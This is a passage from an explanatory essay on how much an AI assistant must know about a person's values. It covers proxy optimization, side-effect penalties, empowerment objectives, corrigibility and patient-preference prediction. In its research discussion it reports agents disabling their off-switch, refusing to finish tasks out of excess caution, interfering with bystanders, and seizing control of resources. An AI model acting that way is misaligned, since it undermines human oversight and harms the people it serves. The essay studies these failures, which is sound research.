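These results describe a robot that optimizes all the way to the end. To see what a weaker search would do, suppose the assistant thinks of some random ways to split the woman's income and picks the one with the highest savings. Her average utility would be:

| Splits considered | Any split allowed | Both amounts between 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.61 | 3.21 |
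| 10 | 1.58 | 3.19 |
| 100 | −0.59 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | −2.88 | 3.18 |

Searching through more splits does her more harm if the assistant can choose any split, but if it has to keep both amounts between 4 and 6, searching through even a thousand does her almost no harm. The assistant knows equally little about her in both columns and makes only one decision in each, so the length of the task doesn't explain the difference.

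### Holding things still, or changing the proxy

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the robot keep everything outside the proxy as it is. Any improvement in the proxy then makes the person better off, as long as the proxy reflects how she values the attributes it includes. The assistant would need to know how much the woman values her savings, but not how much she values anything else.

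The drawback is that the assistant couldn't make worthwhile trade-offs. Suppose she saves 2 units of her income and spends 8 on daily life. Saving 5 and spending 5 would be better for her, but the assistant can't make that change because it would reduce her daily spending. The assistant also has to know what to leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

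Another remedy is for the person to review the assistant's work and change the proxy. At each review she names the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much her utility would rise if she spent a little more of her resources on them. In the income example, the sensitivity is 1/x for savings and 1/y for daily life. When x = 2 and y = 8, these are 0.5 and 0.125, so the assistant should save more.

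Suppose the robot moves one unit a month. If she reviews it every two months, the split is (4, 6) at the first review, and savings are still the right target. At the second review the split is (6, 4), so the target should change to daily life. After that, her utility stays between 3.18 and 3.22. If she reviewed it every seven months, the split would be (9, 1) by the first review, and her utility would have fallen from 2.77 to 2.20. This matches the general result that the person can guarantee improvement only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often she reviews it.

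The guarantee also requires that the robot not waste resources. If it might sacrifice a lot of something the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

The remedies work best together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the person always names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the others fixed, she will eventually reach the best possible state. The robot never has to consider more than two attributes at a time. This is strong theoretical support for the local view, because a series of small, current preferences leads to the best result overall.

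The person still needs to know a lot, though. Neth points out that the person must be able to measure every feature and how much each matters in every state, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. He describes a more modest strategy in which the person only has to notice when things are getting worse, stop the robot and try a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee any improvement, and the harm may not show until much later.

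### Do the values have to be exactly right?

Some people conclude from Yudkowsky's writing that even a slightly wrong set of values would ruin the future if a powerful AI optimized for it. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* examines the reasoning behind this view. Two utility functions may agree about familiar situations but disagree about the strange ones that an extreme search can reach. The option that scores highest on the wrong function might then score no better than a random option on the right one. Carlsmith notes that this doesn't conclusively show that the function has to be exactly right, because it doesn't establish when and why the two functions would disagree.

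He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are slightly wrong in quite specific ways. One example is a future without boredom, where people might repeat a single perfect experience forever. That future lacks an entire value, like a proxy that ignores *y*.

An error in the weights can be much less harmful. If the assistant knows about both savings and daily life but thinks savings matter twice as much, it maximizes 2 ln x + ln y and chooses about (6.7, 3.3). This choice is worth 3.10 to the woman, only 0.12 below the best, even though the assistant perfectly optimized the wrong weights. It would have to give savings 99 times the weight of daily life to choose (9.9, 0.1).

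But a tiny error in the weights can be disastrous if the function has the wrong shape. An assistant that maximizes 1.01x + y has the weights almost right but ignores diminishing returns, so it puts everything into savings. Knowing that the woman would hate to run out of anything is more useful here than knowing her exact weights.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), by researchers at Dovetail Research, studies how wrong an AI's values can be before unlimited optimization ruins the result. The researchers' informal account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, describes a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. If it weighs the two badly enough, it will serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely. In another example, an agent sets two railway switches and rates three of the four possible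 settings exactly as people do, but gives its highest rating to the fourth, which makes the trains crash. Results like these show that a harmful set of values can still count as similar to people's, but not that training is likely to produce one.

If the assistant's estimate of the woman's utility is within ε of the true value for every option it could choose, its choice can't be more than 2ε worse than the best one. At worst, it overrates its choice by ε and underrates the best option by ε. The Dovetail researchers accept that this accuracy would filter out the worst cases, but they doubt that anyone could ensure it, because one bad mistake about one state is enough to break it. A narrow instruction makes this accuracy easier to achieve, because the assistant has to be roughly right about fewer options.

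Carlsmith also thinks many people would shape the future far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. This is a judgment, since nobody has seen a person optimize anything as hard as that would require. If every small difference in values were ruinous, he argues, a future that one person thought perfect would be nearly worthless to another with a slightly different idea of happiness, and people would have to distrust even their future selves in case a book changed their minds. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he adds that he is less worried than Yudkowsky about flawed motives, especially in AI with intermediate capabilities.

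### The cost of agreeing about everything

An assistant could try to avoid these errors by talking to its principal until they agree about everything. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculated how much talking this might take. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, have M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to every state of a task, and a task has at most D states. The agents exchange messages until their expected scores for each objective are within ε of one another, with a total chance of failure of at most δ. Leaving out constants, the number of messages they need is at most:

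MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

Going from one objective to ten multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 1,000. The number of states, D, can be an even bigger problem because it doubles with every yes-or-no detail of the family's new life that could vary. Nayebi also proved a lower limit on the communication required, so no better way of exchanging messages can keep it manageable when the number of objectives or agents grows exponentially. Agents with limited computing power and unclear messages need exponentially longer still.

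The agents in the main result are perfectly rational, which makes this a best case in one respect, but the formula allows for agents that start with very different beliefs. An earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows that two agents who start with the same beliefs can agree about one objective in a number of messages that doesn't depend on D. Nayebi's agents also have to agree about every objective, including any that would never change a decision. So Nayebi's result shows that agreeing about every objective could take impossibly long, but it doesn't show that an assistant has to do this before it can help.

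In his talk *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) similarly argued that aligning AI to "all human values" won't work. He proposes a small set of strictly ranked values, so that no amount of a lower value can outweigh a higher one. The higher values keep the AI from resisting shutdown or tampering with its controls, and the task ranks below them. If the AI instead added everything into one score, a large enough reward for the task could outweigh any finite penalty for resisting shutdown.

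Like the standing orders that Herd suggests, these values are few and much the same for everyone. But they wouldn't help the assistant divide the woman's income, because they protect people's control over the AI and don't describe what people want from it. Nayebi's proof that such an AI benefits people also assumes a vigilant overseer.

### Building a house without the plans

An assistant can also start helping before it knows what the person wants. In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share a reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The assistant has to learn about the goal as it works.

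In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. The person can see the design of a house, but the assistant can't. The design is laid out on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Both players gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for a mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. If they were all equally likely, identifying the right one would take at least 1,300 yes-or-no answers.

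Laidlaw and colleagues' method extends AlphaZero. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The program then uses those predictions to search for actions that should bring the highest average reward. The researchers trained it with a simulated builder, based partly on recordings of five people, and tested it on houses it hadn't seen.

In an early test, a simulated builder working alone finished 71% of the house in 200 actions, each placing or removing a block. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, contributed nothing, and the best of several adjusted versions built 7% of the house. An assistant trained with AssistanceZero built 27%, which raised the total completed to 80% and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

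Laidlaw and colleagues then used a more realistic simulated builder to compare AssistanceZero with assistants based on imitation. One did what it predicted the builder would do next, and another was trained further on recordings of a skilled human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Copies the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
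| Also trained on a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on human recordings and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

AssistanceZero could help early because some of the work required little knowledge of the design. It could dig out the foundation once the person had outlined it, whereas decorations depended on details it couldn't guess. It also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

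This is good evidence that an assistant can help even when the number of possible goals is huge. But the conditions were favourable. The builder was always present, and every wrong block carried the same penalty. The score was a sum over separate blocks, so knowing half the design was worth about half as much as knowing all of it. Either player could also remove a wrong block, whereas a family can't correct a bad choice of city as easily.

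Being unsure whether something matters is also much safer than leaving it out. Suppose the assistant dividing the woman's income is certain that she cares about her savings but thinks there is only a 10% chance that she cares about her daily life. If it averages over both possibilities, it maximizes ln x + 0.1 ln y and chooses about (9.1, 0.9). This is worth 2.11 to her, which is poor but far better than the unlimited loss from a proxy without y. Averaging doesn't protect things the assistant has never thought of.

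### How open-ended are the three tasks?

For the Tuesday meeting, the assistant has about six slots to choose from. Even if it searches them exhaustively, the worst it can do is schedule the meeting during someone's lunch. A crude proxy, such as the earliest slot when everyone is free, will usually be good enough.

The family's move is far more open-ended. If the parents ask for the most space for their money, an assistant that compares ten houses will probably pick a decent one. One that compares every house for sale is more likely to pick a house that is cheap because it floods or lies under a flight path. The parents can reduce this risk by setting a maximum commute and a minimum number of bedrooms. They can also say what bothers them about each shortlist, since they may not realize they care about aircraft noise until they visit a house.

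The task of managing the woman's affairs for ten years can be narrow or broad, depending on what her daughter authorizes. The daughter could set minimum amounts for heating and care, and decide herself whether to sell the house. The assistant would then need to know less about the mother, but the daughter would need to know what to protect. For example, she won't set aside money for taxis on Thursdays unless she knows about her mother's lunches.

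## Can an assistant help without knowing what its principal values?

If the daughter doesn't know about her mother's Thursday lunches, she can't tell the assistant to protect them. But the assistant might protect them anyway if it followed a general rule, such as keeping as many of the mother's options open as possible. Relying on such a rule is the most extreme form of the local view. Christiano expected an AI to keep people in control while they worked out what they wanted, but he also expected it to learn their short-term preferences. Other researchers have looked for rules that would let an assistant help, or at least do little harm, without learning anything about what a person values beyond the task.

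Some of these rules come from research on *side effects*, which are changes an agent makes that its task doesn't require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room. Its designers could forbid breaking vases, but then, like the owner of the Outcome Pump, they would also have to think of everything else in the room. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the alternative as getting an AI to do its task and "do nothing else", and warn that this is hard to define formally.

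### A penalty for changing other goals

One definition comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. In their method, *attainable utility preservation*, the designer gives the agent some extra goals, which can be completely random. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total change it makes to these prospects:

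penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes:

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the assistant has to make room for a hospital bed in the mother's house, and it has three extra goals with prospects of 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. Moving the piano to the garage changes these to 9, 6 and 4, a penalty of 1. Selling the piano changes them to 2, 6 and 7, a penalty of 11. Moving the piano earns a task reward of 1, and selling it earns 1.2. If λ is 0.67, moving it scores about 0.97 and selling it about 0.83, so the assistant keeps the piano even though it doesn't know whether anybody plays it.

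This can work because very different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, so a spill may set back a random goal as well as a real one. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where the side effects included bumping into a person and pushing a crate permanently into a corner. Five random goals were enough to discourage side effects, whereas the agent would probably have needed an enormous number if the prospects for different goals weren't linked. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli needed only one random goal in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live and die by simple rules.

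The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve nearly every goal. The simplest version of the agent still disabled its off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead and most of the effect came later. When λ was above 1, the agent was too cautious to ever finish its task. Finishing would have ended the run, and with it the agent's ability to achieve any other goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is working to guarantee a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, but somebody has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

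A more basic problem for an assistant is that the penalty protects the agent's prospects and not the person's, as Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. If the assistant moved the mother's savings to an account that only it could use, it could still do almost anything with the money, but she could no longer spend it.

### Leaving room for the next task

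Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. If the robot breaks the vase, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. When the agent finishes its present task in situation *s*, it gets a bonus of:

β × Σ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be *i*, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that task would take from *s*, and β is how much future tasks matter. If γ is 0.9, a task two steps away counts for 0.81, and an impossible one counts for nothing. So if the assistant clears the mother's spare room and puts her late husband's letters in the attic, "fetch the letters" still adds to the bonus, but if it throws them away, that task adds nothing.

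A simpler rule would be to reward the agent for being able to return to where it started. But some tasks require actions that can't be undone, such as breaking eggs to make an omelet. Once the agent breaks an egg, it has lost the whole reward, so the rule gives it no reason to avoid other irreversible actions, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

Rewarding future tasks may also lead the agent to interfere with people. If someone is eating, every future task that involves the food will soon be impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. An assistant for the mother might likewise stop her from giving money to her nephew. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The agent earns the bonus for a task only to the extent that the task would have been possible anyway. In their grid worlds, this version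 avoided both side effects and interference.

"Doing nothing" is hard to define. At each step, Turner and colleagues compare acting with doing nothing from that point on. An agent that has opened the front door to leave then has no reason to close it, even if the wind will knock over a vase, because the vase would also break if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare with doing nothing from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. But a robot that rescues a vase from a rubbish conveyor might then collect its reward and put the vase back, so that the world ends up as it would have been without the robot. After ten years of looking after the mother, the assistant would compare its work with a house where nobody had paid the bills, so it could let almost anything decay without that counting as a side effect.

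### Influence over what happens next

These rules limit harm, but the task still has to come from someone. *Empowerment* is a more ambitious idea, because an assistant can use it as its whole aim. It measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next, in bits:

I(a; s⁺) = average of log₂ [P(s⁺ | a) / P(s⁺)]

Here *a* is the person's action and s⁺ is a later situation. Suppose the mother has a phone with four buttons and presses each equally often. If every button calls a different person, her choice carries 2 bits of information about whom she reaches. If two call her daughter and two call a friend, it carries 1 bit. If all four call the same helpline, it carries none. An assistant could give her more influence by repairing the phone, without knowing whom she wants to call.

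In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to maximize a person's empowerment over time, based on how the person behaves. They proved that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees the person at least a certain average level of success. The proof assumes that the person could eventually reach any situation and that their goals are spread evenly over all situations. Real goals aren't spread evenly, since there are situations that hardly anyone wants to be in.

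They first tested the method on a grid where a simulated person walked to a goal while the assistant moved blocks out of the way. With two blocks, it ended up doing about as well as AvE, an earlier empowerment method that relies on random simulated runs. With more blocks it did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate people. The average scores were:

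| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one game, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead without any model of what the cook wanted.

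We can learn less from the comparison about the value of knowing someone's goals, because the method that inferred the cook's reward was probably inferring badly. It did no better than random in one kitchen and much worse in another. Myers and colleagues also didn't run tests with real people. They warn that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants, because people often choose to have fewer options. For example, a couple who choose to have a child can't travel as freely, but they wouldn't want an assistant to try to prevent the child for that reason.

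### Finishing only the obvious part

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models that help people write code. They reasoned that a programmer typing something predictable has little influence on how the program turns out. An assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

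The Empower method cuts existing programs at random points and uses a language model to estimate how likely the text after each cut is. It trains the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 95% and 60%, the first three have a combined probability of 86%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 51%. The assistant therefore learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

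With a language model playing the programmer on 554 competition problems, Empower beat assistants that always made short suggestions or suggestions of random length. For one of the models it trained, Llama 3.1 8B, the programmer solved more than twice as many problems on the first attempt as with the best alternative. In a study with 18 real programmers, each person spent 15 minutes with Empower and 15 minutes with an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text):

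| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use Empower. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result wasn't statistically significant. The figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other model, so they seem to have preferred Empower because it got in their way less, not because it did more for them.

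This is encouraging for the local view, although Ellis and colleagues tested only competition problems and didn't compare Empower with an assistant that asks about the programmer's intentions. But Empower still relies on knowledge of people. It distinguishes routine steps from decisions by using what its language model has learned about what programmers usually write. An assistant for the mother would need similar knowledge to recognize that renewing her home insurance is routine and that renewing her lease may not be. Even a choice that is predictable for most people may be wrong for her.

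### One person's options and another's

An assistant that increases its user's influence may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving her team with nowhere to meet.

They tested this on 400 random layouts of a 5 × 5 grid containing an assistant, its user and a bystander. The two simulated people walked to goals that kept moving, and boxes could block their way. Some assistants maximized the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less influence than when the assistant acted at random:

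| What the assistant could do | Maximizing empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box in the way because the user had no reason to go there.

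The assistants that inferred the user's goal did the most damage once they could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. So knowing more about what the principal wants doesn't protect other people, and may make things worse for them if the assistant has no reason to care about them.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the two people's empowerment together. Among the layouts where the first approach had harmed the bystander, this increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. They gave both people equal weight, but point out that nothing about the grid determines what the weights should be. The family has the same difficulty when a house that suits the parents' jobs is too far from the grandmother's friends.

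Heitzig and Potham propose a rule for weighing people. They measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could reach if they tried, so that being able to choose among *k* goals with certainty gives log₂ k bits. If Iₕ is the power of person *h*, their total for a group is:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ)

With ξ = 1, a group scores about 0.68 if one person can reach eight goals and another can reach two, and 1 if each can reach four. The formula gives more weight to the weaker person, and someone with unlimited power adds nothing to the score. An assistant using it wouldn't need to know what anyone currently wants, but its designers would have made a substantial moral judgment about fairness. Heitzig and Potham derived the rule mathematically and left testing it to a companion paper.

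### Vases and convection currents

Measuring power by goals raises the question of which goals to include. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows why an assistant can't avoid this question. In its example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. An assistant can either let her reach any of the four goals, or block them all and give her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. She can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives her 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of influence. If the assistant helps her with her goals, she has only 13 distinguishable sequences, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes how much influence she *could* have would give her the switches.

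The version of empowerment used by Myers and colleagues avoids this problem if the person ignores the switches, because it depends on what she actually does. But it fails when wires are crossed. If the mother's button for her daughter calls her friend, and the button for her friend calls her daughter, her choice still carries as much information as before, although she reaches the wrong person every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of whether people could attain their goals can guarantee that they keep real power. Such a measure requires a list of goals they might have.

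In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong (2019) had already made a similar objection to formal definitions of low impact. He imagined scientists who announce a low-impact AI that can do only four things. The first three are turning on a green light, a red light and a blue light. The fourth is either turning on a yellow light or starting a nuclear war, and the scientists can't remember which. The yellow light seems obviously harmless, unlike the war. But one can write a utility function under which a yellow light is the worst possible outcome, so an AI that had to be low-impact by every utility function's standards couldn't turn it on.

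Armstrong also pointed out that every action changes the world irreversibly. A robot that crosses a room without breaking the vases still permanently disturbs the convection currents. People want it to protect the vases and ignore the currents, but a formula that treats all changes alike can't make that distinction. Someone has to decide which features of the world are important and how much change to them counts as small.

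He added that a model's assumptions can hide this decision, which may help explain the good results with random goals. The grid worlds contained vases, crates and people but not air, because the designers had already left out nearly everything that doesn't matter. Even a random goal was therefore about something that might matter. In the mother's spare room, an assistant that gave every possible future task the same weight might keep forty boxes of old newspapers and throw out one box of letters, because the newspapers allow forty times as many tasks.

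One commenter thought Armstrong was asking for too much certainty. The commenter expected that an AI with a sensible picture of the world wouldn't take the yellow-light function seriously, and that informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, though not confidence that the chance of failure was below one in a billion. Armstrong replied that he was asking for a way to decide which utility functions are reasonable. They disagreed mainly about how hard this would be. Armstrong's failed attempts had convinced him it was much harder than the rest of the problem.

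But he also argued that it is strictly easier than specifying everything people value. People with very different politics and morals would agree that a careful robot shouldn't smash vases needlessly and needn't worry about convection currents. One rough list of which effects to avoid and which to ignore could therefore serve many principals whose values otherwise conflict.

### How little is enough?

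The list can be shorter when the situation is simple. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that a person in a kitchen could in theory want infinitely many things, so earlier robots considered only goals that were plausible in the scene, such as opening the oven or pouring coffee. For the Tuesday meeting, an assistant could manage with the request and a rule to choose a time that is easy to change.

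To help the family move, an assistant needs more than a list of things to protect. Selling the house closes off many options, so an assistant that only preserved options would never sell it. The parents have to tell it that they want to move and whose options count, since the daughter and the grandmother will both lose some. Even then, the rule of preserving options doesn't settle whether to choose a year with the grandmother or a place at the school.

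So an assistant seems to need at least an instruction, a coarse list of things that matter to most people, and some idea of whose interests count and how much. That is far less than anyone's full value system. With only this, the assistant could avoid many kinds of harm, but somebody else would have to make most choices between decent options. In the mother's spare room, it would probably keep her husband's letters, since most people would want to keep them. It would probably throw out the newspapers, even if he had written the crosswords in them.

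## How far does general knowledge of people replace knowledge of one person?

An assistant that keeps the husband's letters and throws out his newspapers is relying on its *generic prior*, which is what it expects people in general to want before it knows anything about this principal. Knowing that the mother treasured the crosswords he wrote would be part of its *principal-specific model*, which is what it has learned about her own preferences. Today's language models come with a generic prior that takes none of the principal's time, so it matters how often that prior gives the same answer as knowing the principal would. Medical and survey researchers have measured something close to this by comparing predictions about a person with what the person says.

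### Where the generic prior comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. It can better predict how a story continues after a woman finds her brother reading her diary if it has learned that this would probably make her angry. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) attributes models' ability to imitate people to this training on books, articles and social media posts, but notes that researchers dispute how well models do it.

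Suppose that in stories where a host offers a drink, 70% of guests take coffee and 30% take tea. If the model gives coffee a probability of *p*, its average score in training is:

0.7 × ln p + 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

This is highest when p = 0.7, so the model learns how common each choice is. If it must then pour a drink for a guest it knows nothing about, its best guess is coffee, as it will be for every such guest. If the story has already mentioned that caffeine keeps this guest awake, the probability of coffee changes. The same training therefore teaches a model both what people usually want and how to use facts about one person, but the model still needs those facts.

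### When the average is right

If a share *m* of people make the most common choice, an assistant that always assumes that choice will be right for a share *m* of its principals. If a mistake would cost a principal L, the expected loss is:

(1 − m) × L

Almost everyone wants to be woken when the house is on fire, so *m* is close to 1 and the assistant doesn't need to ask. People are much more divided about burial and cremation. If *m* is 0.55 and the wrong funeral is a loss of 20, the expected loss from guessing is 9. If 30% of guests get the wrong drink and each wrong drink is a loss of 1, the expected loss is only 0.3.

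The generic prior also affects how much the assistant should learn from a remark. By Bayes' rule, the odds that she has some preference change like this:

new odds = old odds × (how many times likelier the remark is if she has the preference)

Suppose a remark is four times as likely from someone who wants cremation as from someone who wants burial. If the two wishes are equally common, hearing the remark raises the probability that the person wants cremation from 50% to 80%. But if a remark with the same four-to-one ratio concerns something only one person in a hundred wants, such as no painkillers after surgery, it raises the probability from 1% to only about 4%. The assistant is right to be slow to believe it, since most people who make such a remark don't want to go without painkillers, but the few who do will have to say so very plainly.

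### How well families predict

When a patient can't make decisions and hasn't named anyone to make them, most American states direct doctors to a relative. This *surrogate* is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Surrogates have often known the patient for decades, so how accurately they predict the patient's choices is the closest human test of how much knowing one person helps.

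*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes evidence that the three had reviewed the year before. In 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

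The evidence about discussion is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* covers studies of conditions that affect the mind, in which the median agreement between surrogates and patients was 71%. In a 1994 study, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another, surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher.

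Even a high score may not show that surrogates know the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke. The published counts make it possible to compare the surrogates with a simple rule that assumes everyone makes the more common choice:

| Choice offered | Surrogates right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
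| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or an ordinary clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| The drug or an adaptive trial, which can change as results come in | 49% | 58% |

The study also reports *kappa*, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first row, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug, so the pairs would have agreed 95.1% of the time even if the researchers had matched them at random. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In the last row it is −0.02, which means that surrogates agreed with their own patients no more often than randomly matched pairs would have.

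The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the patients' own answers to determine which choice is more common. Most people could have guessed the more common choice for the first row, but probably not for the last. Still, the surrogates were most accurate where almost anyone could have predicted the patient's choice without knowing them.

The assistant managing the mother's affairs should therefore be careful about relying on her daughter. After years of watching her mother, the daughter may know very well which friends she sees and what she eats for breakfast, but she has never seen her choose between a drug and a clinical trial, and the mother may never have thought about that choice.

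### Predicting from other patients

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a rule that ignores the individual could match the surrogates. They assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. The researchers thought these scenarios were easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68%.

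The rule is bound to fail some people. In one survey it draws on, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, and the rule would be wrong about many of the others. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a more detailed *patient preference predictor* in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey a large population about imagined medical situations, then predict a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, education and religion.

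*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first such predictor built with machine learning. Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and their colleagues used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and a third used more information about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, but the best model's accuracy was 70.6%, so it was wrong for about three people in ten.

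Surrogates care about more than a predictor's accuracy. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using a predictor, but surrogates wanted to decide how to use it. The other five wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on a guess about what the patient would have chosen.

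### A model of one patient

Some philosophers object that a population-based predictor uses the wrong kind of evidence, because even a correct prediction isn't based on the patient's own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed to answer this objection by further training a language model on material from the individual, which could include emails, medical records, questionnaires about imagined treatments, and games that make the person trade one thing for another.

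In one example, a cardiac arrest leaves a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to continue tube feeding. Data about similar women might suggest that she wouldn't, while her own writing might suggest that she would. The proposed model would also estimate how sure she was of her preference and how much she would want her family to decide.

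Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* in April 2026 that they were still working on a detailed prototype and hadn't formally tested it. Other tests of language models in this area are less ambitious. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two kidney transplant offers each of 605 artificial patients would prefer, given some of that patient's earlier choices. The patients were generated from a statistical model of real patients' answers. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. Guessing would be right half the time, so most of its advantage over guessing was already there after one choice. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 improved from 53% with five sample questions to 64%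 with ten, then levelled off. These tests concern a single kind of choice with a few clearly described features, which is much simpler than inferring someone's wishes from twenty years of emails.

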